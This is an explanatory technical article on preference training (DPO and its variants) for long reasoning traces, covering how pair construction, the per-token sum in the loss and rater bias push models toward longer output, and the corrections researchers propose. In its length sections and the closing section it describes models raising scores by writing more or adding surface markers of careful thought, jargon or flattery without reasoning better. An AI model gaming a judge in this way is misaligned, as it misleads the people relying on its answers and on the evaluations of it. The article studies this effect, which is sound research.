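# What pairwise preference training on long reasoning traces teaches about length and style

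## How models are trained by comparing reasoning traces

A reasoning model is a language model that writes out its working before it answers. Researchers call this working a reasoning trace, or a chain of thought. The model may use it to restate the problem, try an approach, check its arithmetic, drop the approach and start again.

Developers use preference training, among other methods, to shape reasoning traces. A developer takes two outputs for the same prompt, called a preference pair, marks one as chosen and the other as rejected, and adjusts the model to favour the chosen one. The method became popular for summaries and chat replies, which a person can read and compare in a minute or two. Reasoning traces are different, mainly because they are much longer.

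Developers measure that size in tokens, the word fragments that a model reads and writes, each roughly three-quarters of an English word. *Stealing Reasoning Traces from Proprietary LLM APIs* (2026) gives median trace lengths for six models whose weights anyone can download. Kimi-K3 had the lowest median, at 5,700 tokens, and the highest was 25,400, or about 19,000 words of reasoning for one prompt. Traces from two proprietary models were much shorter, with medians of 1,100 tokens for Opus 4.8 and 1,700 for GPT-5.6-Sol.

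Length also varies between problems, and between two runs of one model on the same problem. Even a one-token change can affect it. *Beyond the Opening* (2026) took the beginning of an existing trace, replaced only its first token, and had the model continue from there. The length of the continuation changed substantially.

### The stages of training

Training starts from a base model, which has learned to predict the next token in a very large body of text. In supervised fine-tuning (SFT), developers collect prompts with complete traces and answers, often written by another model, and train the base model to reproduce those traces and answers. Preference training usually comes next. The last stage is reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. The model attempts each problem, a program checks the final answers against a known solution or a set of tests, and training then makes the successful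 attempts more likely.

Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues (2025), in *Olmo 3*, documented such a recipe in full, with the data and the intermediate models. Their 32-billion-parameter reasoning model went through SFT on about 2.25 million examples, many of them with traces by the open models QwQ-32B and DeepSeek R1. Preference training used 200,000 prompts and reinforcement learning roughly 100,000. The team tested the model after each stage:

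| Benchmark | After SFT | After preference training | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2025 (competition mathematics) | 66.2 | 70.7 | 72.5 |
| LiveCodeBench v3 (programming) | 75.8 | 81.9 | 83.5 |
| ZebraLogic (logic puzzles) | 70.5 | 74.5 | 76.0 |
| IFEval (following precise instructions) | 83.9 | 80.6 | 89.0 |
| AlpacaEval 2 (chat, scored by a language model) | 69.1 | 78.6 | 74.2 |

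On mathematics, programming and logic, preference training improved the model more than the reinforcement learning that followed, although a longer reinforcement learning run later brought the AIME score to 78.1. Preference training also made the model slightly worse at following precise instructions. Its biggest gain was on AlpacaEval, where a language model judges which reply is better, but reinforcement learning then reversed part of that gain.

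Not everyone uses all the stages. Ettinger and colleagues note that the developers of OpenThinker3 and s1 stopped after SFT, and those of SmolLM3 did preference training but no reinforcement learning. The Olmo team kept preference training partly because reinforcement learning helped more after it than straight after SFT.

### The Bradley-Terry model and the DPO loss

To learn from comparisons, a developer needs a rule that links the quality of two responses to the chance that a rater picks one over the other. The usual rule is the Bradley-Terry model, which two statisticians published in 1952:

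$$p^*(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \frac{\exp\big(r^*(x,y_1)\big)}{\exp\big(r^*(x,y_1)\big)+\exp\big(r^*(x,y_2)\big)} = \sigma\big(r^*(x,y_1)-r^*(x,y_2)\big)$$

Here $x$ is the prompt, and $y_1$ and $y_2$ are two responses to it. For a reasoning model, a response means the trace and the answer together. The sign $\succ$ means "preferred to", and $p^*$ is the probability of that preference. The score $r^*$ is the rater's hidden valuation of a response. The function $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$ turns any number into a probability. Two responses with equal scores each win half the time. A response that scores one point higher than the other wins 73% of comparisons, and one that scores three points higher wins 95%. Only the difference between the scores matters, so adding ten points to both doesn't change the probability.

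The older way to use this rule has two steps. Developers fit a reward model, which is a separate network that scores responses as the rater would, and then run reinforcement learning against its scores. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, showed how to skip the reward model. They began from the usual goal of that reinforcement learning, which is to earn a high reward while staying close to a starting model. This goal has a known exact solution:

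$$\frac{\pi_r(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)} = \frac{e^{\,r(x,y)/\beta}}{Z(x)}$$

In this formula, $\pi_r(y \mid x)$ is the probability that the ideal model gives to response $y$, and $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the same probability under the starting model, called the reference model. The function $r$ is the reward, and the number $\beta$ sets how strongly training keeps the model close to the reference model. $Z(x)$ makes the probabilities add up to one. It is a sum over every possible response, so it can't be computed in practice.

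Solving the equation for the reward gives $r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi_r(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x)$. The troublesome term depends on the prompt alone. It is therefore the same for both responses in a pair, and it cancels when the Bradley-Terry model subtracts one reward from the other. What remains contains only probabilities that a language model can compute. From it Rafailov and colleagues obtained the loss for direct preference optimization, or DPO, which is the quantity that training makes as small as possible:

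$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\,\mathbb{E}_{\mathcal{D}}\Big[\log\sigma\big(\beta\,g_\theta(x,y_w)-\beta\,g_\theta(x,y_l)\big)\Big], \qquad g_\theta(x,y)=\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}$$

$\mathcal{D}$ is the dataset of pairs, and $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over it. The chosen response is $y_w$, for "winner", and the rejected one is $y_l$, for "loser". The model being trained is $\pi_\theta$, with adjustable weights $\theta$. The reference model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is usually the model after SFT, and its weights stay frozen.

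$g_\theta$ measures how much more probable a response has become since preference training began. The loss is low when the chosen response has gained more than the rejected one. At the start neither probability has changed, so the model is effectively guessing and the loss on each pair is $\log 2$, about 0.69. Each update then raises the probability of the chosen text and lowers that of the rejected text. Updates are largest for pairs the model still ranks incorrectly, and they shrink as it ranks a pair correctly by a wider margin.

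This loss depends only on the gap between the two responses, so the chosen response can become less probable if the rejected one falls faster. Pang, Yuan and colleagues (2024) saw this in *Iterative Reasoning Preference Optimization* when they trained Llama-2-70B-Chat on solutions to school mathematics problems. They added a second term to the loss that directly rewards the model for giving the chosen solution a high probability. After one round of training on the same pairs, accuracy was 73.1% with the extra term and 61.8% without it.

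### One label for a whole trace

A language model writes one token at a time, so the log-probability of a response is a sum over its tokens:

$$\log \pi_\theta(y \mid x) = \sum_{t=1}^{|y|} \log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

where $|y|$ is the number of tokens, $y_t$ is the token at position $t$ and $y_{<t}$ is everything before it. (Because it is a sum, the number of tokens can itself affect the loss.) Every token of the chosen response enters the DPO loss with a plus sign and every token of the rejected response with a minus sign. Nothing in the formula marks the line where the solution was won or lost.

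A pair of 10,000-token traces gives the model 20,000 tokens of text but only one label, which carries at most one bit of information because it is a choice between two options. The label applies to each trace as a whole, so it favours 3,000 tokens spent on a wrong approach if the chosen trace later recovered, and it counts against correct steps if the rejected trace slipped near the end. The label also doesn't record how much better the chosen trace was. *Direct Preference Optimization with an Offset* (2024) makes this point about the Bradley-Terry model in general, which gives the probability of a preference but not its extent.

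At one bit per pair, a few pairs would give a model too little to learn from. With 200,000 pairs, accidental differences tend to average out. If a phrase appears as often in rejected traces as in chosen ones, training makes it more likely in some pairs and less likely in others, and the effects roughly cancel. But if a feature appears on the chosen side in most pairs, training consistently reinforces it, whether or not it had anything to do with why those traces won. So what a model learns depends a great deal on how its developers built the pairs.

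Some researchers have tried labeling individual steps instead of whole solutions. In *Step-DPO* (2024), Lai, Tian and colleagues argued that most wrong solutions in mathematics start out correct, so rejecting a whole solution also rejects its correct steps. They had a model write solutions in numbered steps, collected those with wrong answers, and used GPT-4 or human checkers to find the first mistaken step. The model then wrote new continuations from the last correct point, and the researchers paired a correct next step, as the preferred response, with the mistaken one. The loss is the DPO loss with a single step in place of the full response. Training on about 10,000 such pairs raised accuracy by nearly 3% on MATH, a test of competition problems, for models with more than 70 billion parameters. A successor, *Full-Step-DPO* (2025), scores every step instead of only the first bad one, and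 *The Periodic Table of LLM Reasoning* (2026), a survey, describes a wider move toward step-level comparison. These methods need a person or a model to judge which step was wrong. That is manageable in a short numbered solution but harder in a long trace where the model makes a mistake, notices it and turns back, since the "wrong" step may be part of a sound search.

### Four ways to build a pair

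In mathematics and programming, the obvious method is to pair a right answer with a wrong one. Pang and colleagues had their model write 30 solutions to each training problem, sorted them by whether the final number matched the known answer, and formed ten pairs per problem, each with one right and one wrong solution. They trained the model on these pairs, had the improved model write new solutions, and repeated the cycle. Four rounds raised accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school word problems, from 55.6% to 81.6%, so labeling whole traces can improve a model. But because they checked only the final answer, a trace that reached the right number by a lucky error would have counted as right.

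Another method labels traces by which model wrote them, with the stronger model's trace chosen and the weaker model's rejected. Ettinger and colleagues did this for Olmo 3, using Qwen 3 32B for the chosen traces and Qwen 3 0.6B, a model about a fiftieth of the size, for the rejected ones. They filtered the chosen traces for topic and similar criteria but left the rejected ones unfiltered, reasoning that even an incorrect response may provide a useful contrast. They had found that further SFT on the stronger model's traces made their own model worse, but that the same traces helped when paired with worse ones. Learning from the difference between paired traces is called delta learning.

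A judge model can also choose the preferred output. In *Thinking LLMs* (2024), researchers at Meta, Berkeley and New York University asked Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small chat model, to write down its thoughts before replying to ordinary requests. They sampled eight outputs per request, had a judge model score the replies, and paired the highest scorer with the lowest. This method works for tasks without an answer key, such as writing marketing copy or answering health questions, but the judge's preferences influence the training. The researchers knew that some judges favour long replies and that replies would grow with every round of training, so they added an adjustable length penalty to the scores.

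The last method ranks traces by length. *Thinking Preference Optimization* (2025), for example, uses a long trace as the chosen response and a short one as the rejected response. Developers can reverse the comparison when they want brevity. For the version of Olmo 3 that answers without a reasoning trace, Ettinger and colleagues adjusted the lengths in their preference data to encourage concise replies. Such pairs are meant to change the length of a model's responses, but the other three kinds may also do so unintentionally, because correct responses, and those from strong models or preferred by a judge, can each have a typical length.

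### Judging the trace or only the answer

These methods also differ in whether anyone reads the trace. The checkers in Step-DPO had to read the working to find the first mistake. The judge in *Thinking LLMs* saw only the reply. Its designers said they knew of no judge that could evaluate thoughts, and that they ultimately wanted a good reply. The Olmo 3 labels required no reading at all.

Developers disagree about whether rewards should depend on the trace, but hiding it from the judge does not keep it out of training. The pairs in *Thinking LLMs* contained both the thoughts and the reply, and the DPO loss covered both. If drafting a reply and then criticising the draft tends to produce replies that the judge prefers, drafting will be more common in the chosen outputs, and training will make it more frequent even though the judge never saw a draft. Verbal habits that merely happen to accompany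 good replies will spread in the same way.

The results fit this account. Asking the untrained model to think first cut its win rate on AlpacaEval from 24.9% to 17.3%. After one round of training, the thinking model still trailed a control model that the researchers trained in the same way but without thoughts. After three rounds, the thinking model reached 52.5%, modestly above the control's peak of 48.4%, even though the training gave no direct feedback on the thoughts themselves.

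### What separates a chosen trace from a rejected one

Some early pairs were much simpler than today's. *PORT* (Lahlou, Abubaker and Hacid, 2024), which appeared two months after similar work by Pang and colleagues, used the 7,473 human-written solutions in the GSM8K training set. These average between four and five steps each, far fewer than today's long traces. Each pair compared two possible next steps after a correct opening, not two whole traces. The chosen step came from the human solution, and the rejected step, depending on the scheme, either came from a weaker model or was the chosen step with its digits replaced at random.

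In the pairs with random digits, both steps have the same words in the same order and the same number of characters, so the label carries no information about length or style. Training on these pairs still raised Falcon2-11B's score on GSM8K, from 55.4% after SFT to 58.9% after DPO. On AQuA, a harder set of algebra questions not used in the training, its score rose from 30.7% to 35.0%, although the test has 254 questions, so the gain is eleven more correct answers. Its scores on science questions hardly changed.

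Pairs of full traces offer far less control. In *Decomposing the Delta*, Lee, Zhou and colleagues (2026) had a language model grade traces from a 32-billion-parameter model and a 3-billion-parameter model on five qualities, each on a scale from 1 to 5. The larger model's traces scored higher on all five, by 2.0 points for whether each step follows from the one before, about 1.7 or 1.8 for the overall plan, the use of the given facts and the arithmetic, and 1.2 for how much of the text was useful.

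They also tested how much the correct answer matters. Using solutions from a single model, they built four sets of pairs: right over wrong, right over right, wrong over wrong, and wrong over right. They then trained an 8-billion-parameter model on each set. Every set raised its mathematics score, from about 71.1% to between 71.9% and 73.0%, with right over wrong doing best. The gains are small, and the answer label could account for a good part of the largest one. But the model improved even when trained to prefer wrong answers over right ones, so it must be learning something from the pairs besides which answer is correct.

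A chosen trace may contain sounder reasoning than the rejected one. It may also be longer, contain more hedging and self-checking, and use phrases typical of the model that wrote it. The label is the same whichever of these differences led to the choice, so the model being trained could learn any of them.

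## The view that comparison rewards length

Length is probably the easiest difference for a model to learn from a preference pair, because writing more takes no extra skill at mathematics or programming. If the chosen traces in a dataset tend to be longer, a model can lower its loss by writing more, without reasoning any better.

Pairwise training is likely to reward length for two separate reasons, and addressing one does not address the other. Raters, whether people or models, often pick the longer response, so the labels favor length. The DPO loss also adds up a term for every token, so length can influence training even when the labels are unbiased.

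### Raters and reward models that favour longer text

Much of the evidence about labels dates from 2023 and concerns chat models. In *A Long Way to Go*, Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023) trained 7-billion-parameter Llama models on three datasets, using the older method of a separate reward model and reinforcement learning. WebGPT contains human judgments of long answers to general questions. Stack contains Stack Exchange answers ranked by upvotes. In RLCD, a language model wrote both responses, one of them from a prompt that asked for worse output, such as an unhelpful answer.

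| | WebGPT | Stack | RLCD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pairs in which the longer response won | 55.7% | 59.6% | 63.1% |
| Correlation between reward score and length | 0.72 | 0.55 | 0.67 |
| Average output before reinforcement learning (tokens) | 100 | 203 | 59 |
| Average output afterwards (tokens) | 230 | 257 | 94 |
| Share of the reward gain not due to length | 2% | 53% | 27% |
| Win rate over the starting model, ordinary reward | 58% | 58% | 63% |
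| Win rate over the starting model, length-only reward | 56% | 59% | 64% |

The labels had only a mild bias toward longer outputs, but the reward models had a strong one. To see how much of the improvement came from length, Singhal and colleagues sorted outputs into bins 20 tokens wide and compared rewards before and after training within each bin. On WebGPT, almost all of the gain disappeared. More of it remained on Stack, perhaps because the answers there were already close to the maximum length.

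They then replaced the reward model with a formula that scored an output only on how close it came to a target length. In simulated ratings, judge models scored the results about as highly as those from the ordinary reward model.

To test whether simulated raters simply prefer long answers, the researchers sampled eight outputs from the starting model and kept the longest. On WebGPT these averaged 141 tokens, against 118 for the model trained on length alone, yet they won only 48% of comparisons with the starting model's ordinary outputs. So training for length did more than add words. The researchers suspect that the penalty for straying from the starting model discouraged padding and repetition, which pushed the model toward more descriptive answers. Without the penalty, the win rate of the model trained on length alone fell to 53% on WebGPT and 51% on RLCD.

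Balancing the data by length helped in some cases. Singhal and colleagues discarded pairs until the longer and the shorter response won equally often at each length gap. On Stack, this removed the correlation between length and reward. The final model wrote 148 tokens on average, fewer than before training, and beat the model trained on unbalanced data in 57% of comparisons. On RLCD, balancing lowered the correlation only from 0.67 to 0.62. The researchers also examined individual pairs and found that the reward models had learned little from most of them. The pairs the models ranked with confidence were mostly ones where the longer response had won, and their most confident mistakes were mostly on pairs where the shorter one had won.

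Shen, Zheng and colleagues (2023), in *Loose lips sink ships*, found a weaker link between length and reward in three reward models trained on Anthropic's dialogue data, with correlations between 0.18 and 0.39. Reinforcement learning still made the answers of one model, Alpaca, 34% longer. To reduce this effect, they trained a second, much smaller reward model alongside the main one, with a higher learning rate and random noise added to its input. The noise disrupted the meaning of the text, so the small model could learn little besides crude features such as length. Training combined the two models' scores, which weakened the training pressure on the main model to learn those features, and the researchers then discarded the small model. With the resulting reward model, Alpaca's answers grew by 14%, and human raters somewhat preferred them to answers from the version trained with an ordinary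 reward model.

Human raters show the same tendency in newer data. *BA-DPO* (Ferrara, Rumi and Bonchi, 2026) analysed MultiPref, a public dataset that records which of 227 annotators made each judgment. When one response had at least 1.5 times as many words as the other, annotators had about a 73% chance of choosing the longer one. Some of those longer answers were surely better, but we can't tell how many from the votes alone. Ferrara and colleagues prove that the judgments would be identical whether length added real quality or every annotator was equally biased toward length.

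### DPO on nearly balanced data

Park, Rafailov and colleagues (2024) showed in *Disentangling Length from Quality in Direct Preference Optimization* that DPO has the same problem, even though it has no separate reward model to exploit. They trained Pythia 2.8B, a small open model, on Anthropic's dialogues and on summaries of Reddit posts. The preferred dialogue responses averaged 79.6 tokens and the rejected ones 75.7. For summaries, the averages were 37.9 and 35.2.

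After DPO, the model's outputs were about twice as long on average, far longer than either the chosen or the rejected responses, so imitating the chosen responses can't explain the increase. On the dialogues, most of the increase came in the first tenth of the first pass through the data, and the win rate, with GPT-4 as the judge, peaked at the same point. Park and colleagues suspect that the model quickly learned to write more, which raised its win rate because GPT-4 is known to favor longer responses, and then failed to learn subtler features of the data.

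Park and colleagues also examined DPO's implicit reward, which is $\beta$ times the log-ratio $g_\theta$ from the DPO loss. On the responses in the dataset, this reward had little or no correlation with length. On the trained model's own outputs, length explained 30% to 46% of the reward's variance. They concluded that the bias appears when the model moves outside its training data.

Some of that correlation is arithmetic, though. A model tends to pick tokens to which it assigns higher probability than the reference model does, so the log-ratio accumulates as the output grows. Any model that differs from its reference would show some correlation, even one with no bias toward length. The doubling of output length is better evidence that comparison rewards length.

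### A sum over tokens

The second reason to expect verbosity lies in the loss itself. The log-ratio of a response equals its number of tokens multiplied by the average log-ratio per token. If $\bar g_w$ and $\bar g_l$ are those averages for the chosen and rejected responses, the margin inside the DPO loss is

$$m = \beta\big(|y_w|\,\bar g_w - |y_l|\,\bar g_l\big)$$

and the loss on the pair is $-\log\sigma(m)$.

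Suppose the chosen trace has 12,000 tokens, the rejected trace has 4,000, and $\beta$ is 0.1, a common setting. At the start of training, every token's log-ratio is zero and the loss is 0.69. Suppose training then raises the log-ratio of every token in both traces by 0.001, which makes each token about 0.1% more probable. The chosen trace gains $12{,}000 \times 0.001 = 12$ and the rejected trace gains 4. The margin becomes $0.1 \times (12 - 4) = 0.8$, and the loss falls to 0.37.

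The loss has nearly halved, although the change treated both traces identically and taught the model nothing about why one was better. A rise of 0.005 per token would bring the loss down to 0.02. Because DPO makes smaller updates as the margin widens, the model would then learn almost nothing more from that pair, including about reasoning. If each log-ratio is divided by the length of its trace, a rise of 0.001 per token makes both averages 0.001, so the margin stays at zero and the loss stays at 0.69.

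The same imbalance affects particular phrases. Suppose "wait, let me check" appears once every 200 tokens in both traces, so that the chosen trace contains it 60 times and the rejected trace 20 times. Each update on this pair raises the phrase's probability in 60 places and lowers it in 20. The effects on a shared habit cancel out only when it appears a similar number of times in both traces, and a large difference in length usually prevents that.

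A trace's length depends on when the model writes the token that ends it, so making tokens more probable does not in itself make traces longer. Suppose, as a rough model, that the chance of stopping is 1 in 8,000 at every token, so that traces average 8,000 tokens. Halving that chance doubles the average length and raises the log-probability of each decision to continue by about 0.00006. If the chosen trace is 8,000 tokens longer than the rejected one, it contains 8,000 more of these decisions, which widens the margin between the two by about 0.5. The ending token becomes less probable by the same amount in both traces, so it does not affect the margin. The effect is small for one pair, but if the chosen trace is longer in most pairs, training will repeatedly push toward longer traces.

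#### When every token can become more probable

Training can raise the probabilities of nearly all tokens in both traces at once when another model wrote them. The reference model would have phrased many things differently, so it gives those tokens lower probabilities than it could. Two Qwen models wrote the traces in the Olmo 3 pairs, so a uniform rise is possible there.

It isn't possible, on average, for traces sampled from the reference model itself:

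$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_{\text{ref}}}\left[\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}\right] = -D_{\text{KL}}\big(\pi_{\text{ref}}\,\|\,\pi_\theta\big) \le 0$$

$D_{\text{KL}}$ is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a measure of the difference between two probability distributions that is never negative. The reference model's samples appear in proportion to the probabilities it gives them. Probabilities must add up to one, so raising some lowers others, and the average log-ratio over the samples can only fall or stay at zero. Developers who keep only the best and worst of several samples loosen this limit a little, because some of the fall can occur in the samples they discard. The stopping effect occurs in either case, since it needs only a consistent difference in length.

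#### When the chosen trace is shorter

With the labels swapped, the chosen trace has 4,000 tokens and the rejected one 12,000. The same uniform rise then moves the margin to −0.8 and raises the loss to 1.17. A uniform fall of 0.001 per token would lower the loss to 0.37. Unlike a uniform rise, a uniform fall is possible for traces from any source, because a model can always move probability from both traces to other text.

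The loss does not determine how long that other text will be. Liu, Bai and colleagues (2024) similarly argue in *Length Desensitization in Direct Preference Optimization* that discouraging a long rejected response does not necessarily make the short chosen one more likely. Pairs with a shorter chosen response may therefore not undo the effect of pairs with a longer one. That could help explain why Park and colleagues saw such a large increase in length on data whose lengths were nearly balanced, although their experiments don't test this directly.

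Liu and colleagues also derive DPO's sensitivity to length, but their derivation has a gap. They differentiate the loss with respect to the probability of each whole response and find that the derivative is larger for the less probable response. Longer responses are usually less probable, so they conclude that training has a stronger effect on longer responses. But training adjusts the model's weights, so the derivative has to be converted to one with respect to the weights. This conversion multiplies it by the response's probability, which cancels the division by that probability in the original derivative. Both responses have the same coefficient in the resulting gradient, which Ferrara and colleagues write out. The longer response still has more influence, but only because it contributes more tokens.

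### What the corrections change

Researchers have proposed several changes to the formula. R-DPO, the method of Park and colleagues, starts from the same goal as DPO but charges the model a fee of $\alpha$ for each token. The usual algebra then gives a margin with an extra term:

$$m_{\text{R-DPO}} = \beta\,g_\theta(x,y_w) - \beta\,g_\theta(x,y_l) + \alpha\big(|y_w| - |y_l|\big)$$

The extra term makes the update smaller when the chosen response is longer, because the pair then looks partly learned already, and larger when the chosen response is shorter. The term doesn't change the sum over tokens, so a uniform rise still widens the margin by 0.8 in the example above. On the dialogue data, R-DPO improved win rates by close to 20% over an ordinary DPO model with answers of the same average length.

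SimPO scores a response by its average log-probability per token instead of the sum, and it drops the reference model. SamPO keeps the reference model but samples equal numbers of tokens from the two responses, so in the example it would compare 4,000 tokens with 4,000. In both methods, raising the log-probability of every token by the same amount doesn't change the margin.

LD-DPO, from Liu and colleagues, treats the extra part of the longer response separately. If $l_p$ is the length of the shorter response, each response of length $l$ has the modified probability

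$$\hat\pi_\theta(y\mid x) = \prod_{i=1}^{l_p} p(y_i\mid x,y_{<i})\;\prod_{i=l_p+1}^{l} p(y_i\mid x,y_{<i})^{\alpha}$$

The developer chooses $\alpha$ between 0 and 1. (This $\alpha$ is unrelated to the one in R-DPO.) At 1 the method is ordinary DPO, and at 0 the tokens beyond the shorter response's length don't count. At 0.5 each extra token counts half, and the margin in the example grows by 0.4 instead of 0.8.

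Liu and colleagues compared these methods on six versions of Llama 2, Llama 3 and Qwen 2, using 60,000 chat pairs. The table shows AlpacaEval 2 results for Llama-3-8B-Instruct. The length-controlled win rate is the benchmark score, statistically corrected for the judge's preference for long answers.

| Method | Margin gained in the worked example | Average answer (tokens) | Length-controlled win rate |
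|---|---|---|---|
| Before preference training | – | 326 | 38.3% |
| DPO | 0.8 | 393 | 40.2% |
| R-DPO | 0.8, with an offset for the length gap | 318 | 41.1% |
| SimPO | 0 | 374 | 39.1% |
| SamPO | 0 | 368 | 40.8% |
| LD-DPO ($\alpha$ = 0.5) | 0.4 | 308 | 44.0% |

LD-DPO had the highest length-controlled win rate on all six models, and its answers were roughly 8% to 38% shorter than DPO's. Liu and colleagues also say that it substantially improves reasoning, but their benchmark results offer limited support for this. Averaged over eight tests of knowledge and reasoning, its advantage over DPO was less than one point on every model.

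SimPO and SamPO completely remove the uniform-rise effect, but models trained with them still gave longer answers than the starting model. One likely reason is that the labels still favoured length. Dividing by length also has a drawback, because a decisive token in a 12,000-token trace then counts a third as much as one in a 4,000-token trace.

#### Early tokens

The setting of $\alpha$ also gives some evidence about where the useful information in a response lies. On Llama-3-8B-Instruct, quality was best at $\alpha = 0.5$, where the extra tokens of the longer response count half. Most of the reduction in length had also happened by 0.5. When Liu and colleagues ignored the extra tokens entirely, the model gave the chosen response a higher probability than the rejected one in more of the pairs.

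This suggests that much of DPO's useful signal comes from the earlier part of a chat answer, though the last comparison is weaker evidence than it appears. It used raw probabilities, which fall with every added token, so cutting a long chosen response by itself makes the response more probable. Quality also dropped when $\alpha$ was set to zero, so the later tokens carried some useful signal too. The result may not hold for reasoning traces. Cutting a 12,000-token trace at 4,000 tokens would remove the final answer and could leave only a restatement of the problem and two abandoned approaches.

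### Estimating the bias from the votes

The method that Ferrara and colleagues proposed in September 2026, bias-adjusted DPO or BA-DPO, learns the size of the correction from the data. A developer names an attribute, such as being the longer response, and the training adds one number for it to the margin:

$$m_{\text{BA-DPO}} = \beta\,g_\theta(x,y_w) - \beta\,g_\theta(x,y_l) + \theta_k\big(\delta_w - \delta_l\big)$$

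Here $\delta$ is 1 for a response with the attribute and 0 for one without it, and $\theta_k$ is the estimated bias of annotator $k$, which is separate from the model's weights, also written $\theta$. All annotators can also share a single bias value. The model learns less from a pair when the annotator's bias favors the winner and more when it favors the loser.

On MultiPref, with length as the named attribute, DPO lengthened a 0.5-billion-parameter Qwen model's answers by 96 tokens, from the reference model's 289, and an 8-billion-parameter Llama model's by 68, from 310. BA-DPO removed about half of each increase. R-DPO removed 77% of the increase for Qwen and 89% for Llama, while SamPO produced longer answers than DPO.

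Removing more of the preference for length isn't necessarily better, since some longer answers are better. To check for overcorrection, Ferrara and colleagues measured how accurately each model's implicit reward predicted new human judgments, both on pairs with a large length difference and on the other pairs. DPO was more accurate on the pairs with a large length difference, by 13 percentage points for the small model and 9 or 10 for the large one, which suggests that it had learned the annotators' preference for length. BA-DPO reduced this gap to between 0 and 5 points. R-DPO reversed it, to about −4 points, which the researchers interpreted as a new bias toward short answers.

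Their data are also perhaps the clearest sign that labels are only part of the problem. The annotators favoured answers with Markdown formatting, such as headings and bullet points, almost exactly as much as they favoured longer ones. Yet DPO increased length by far more than length varied between training runs, and changed the rate of Markdown by less than that rate varied between runs. If the labels alone drove the result, both would be expected to rise. The difference fits an explanation based on the sum over tokens, but the two attributes are hard to compare directly, and more than half of the reference model's answers already contained Markdown.

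Removing one bias can also expose another. When Ferrara and colleagues ran R-DPO at its published strength, answers fell sharply to 138 tokens and the rate of Markdown rose from about 62% under DPO to 70%.

### Noise from sampled traces

Most of these experiments involved chat answers. Zhu, Chen and colleagues (2025) studied reasoning models in *From Noisy Traces to Stable Gradients*, focusing more on noise than on bias. If a rater judges only the final answers, training would ideally compare the total probability of each answer, summed over every trace that could lead to it. There are too many possible traces to sum over, so developers use the one trace that the model happened to write. Another trace could have reached the same answer with half the tokens and produced a different loss.

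Zhu and colleagues sampled five responses per question from three models distilled from DeepSeek R1, first with reasoning traces switched on and then with them off.

| With traces, compared with no traces | R1-Qwen-7B | R1-Qwen-1.5B | R1-0528-Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average length of the output | 3.17 times | 2.72 times | 1.86 times |
| Variance of the length | 2.91 times | 1.32 times | 1.11 times |
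| Variance of the log-probability | 10.17 times | 3.68 times | 1.23 times |

The traces made up 55% to 64% of the tokens, and trace tokens were harder to predict than final-answer tokens. This makes the margin of any single pair less reliable. The noise doesn't systematically favour long traces and tends to average out over many pairs, but it slows down the model's other learning.

Zhu and colleagues proposed bias-variance optimized preference optimization (BVPO), which mixes the ordinary loss with a second DPO loss on answers written without a trace. If the ordinary loss has weight $\alpha$, the variance due to sampled traces is multiplied by $\alpha^2$, so an equal mixture leaves a quarter of it. The mixture adds some bias because the second loss does not include reasoning. On AlpacaEval 2, with traces switched on, the 7-billion-parameter model had a win rate of 26.1% with BVPO, against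 18.3% with DPO. The other two models, whose traces were less noisy, gained about two points each. But BVPO also trains on a second set of pairs, so some of the gain may come from the additional data.

### From hundreds of tokens to thousands

Raters' bias toward length carries over only partly to reasoning traces. Annotators who skim two chat answers may take length as a sign of effort, but many trace datasets don't use such annotators. Length is not a criterion when a program checks the answers or a rule always chooses the stronger model's trace, though the winning traces may still be longer.

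The effect of the loss should grow with scale, since it depends on the difference in tokens. In Park and colleagues' dialogue data the average difference was about four tokens, so a uniform rise of 0.001 would change the margin by 0.0004 on average. In the example with traces of 12,000 and 4,000 tokens, the same rise changes the margin by 0.8, about 2,000 times as much. The danger is therefore larger for long traces, but a uniform rise alone can hardly explain the doubling that Park and colleagues observed in short answers.

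R-DPO's correction can become too large on long traces. Ferrara and colleagues set $\alpha$ to 0.005, a quarter of its published strength, but this still adds 40 to the margin when the traces differ by 8,000 tokens. A pair with a longer chosen trace would then have practically no influence on training, while one with a shorter chosen trace would keep influencing it at nearly full strength until the model had widened the margin by about 40. A developer would have to reduce $\alpha$ to around 0.0001 to get an offset of 0.8. BA-DPO avoids this problem when its attribute is "at least 1.5 times as long", because the correction is then the same for a gap of 100 tokens or 8,000.

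Zhu and colleagues trained each of their reasoning models with both DPO and SimPO, which provides one direct test of this view. If summing over tokens did serious damage, SimPO should have scored higher, because it averages instead. Yet averaged over six mathematics benchmarks, DPO scored 61.0 and SimPO 60.4 on the 7-billion-parameter model, DPO scored 47.8 and SimPO 45.9 on the smallest, and both scored 75.2 on the third. The test is limited because each model had written its own pairs, which is the case where a uniform rise isn't possible on average, and because SimPO also differs from DPO in having no reference model. A more demanding test would use long chosen traces and short rejected ones, both written by other models, and change only whether the loss divides by length.

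## The view that comparison rewards the appearance of careful thought

Raters can quickly notice signs of effort besides length. A trace also looks careful when it includes the word "wait", revisions of earlier steps, numbered lists, technical vocabulary or comments about certainty. On this view, raters reward these markers whether or not the reasoning is sound, and a model trained on their choices learns to produce them.

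The view combines three claims that need separate evidence: that judges prefer a marker of careful thought, that training on their choices makes the marker more common, and that the marker serves no useful purpose. Judges could like numbered lists without the trained model ever writing more of them. A model could also write "wait" more often as a by-product of learning to check its work, which is useful. Most of the research concerns what judges prefer.

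### Structure, jargon and vagueness

To test whether a judge favors a marker, researchers need pairs of responses that differ in little else. In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) made such pairs by having a language model rewrite answers to short questions. Each rewrite added one feature: extra length, list formatting, jargon, flattering agreement with the user, or vagueness, which here means many broad claims in place of a few specific ones. A second rewrite produced a version without the feature, so both answers had been through the same process. In one example about exercise, adding jargon turned a plain remark on healthy blood pressure into a sentence about "hemodynamic homeostasis".

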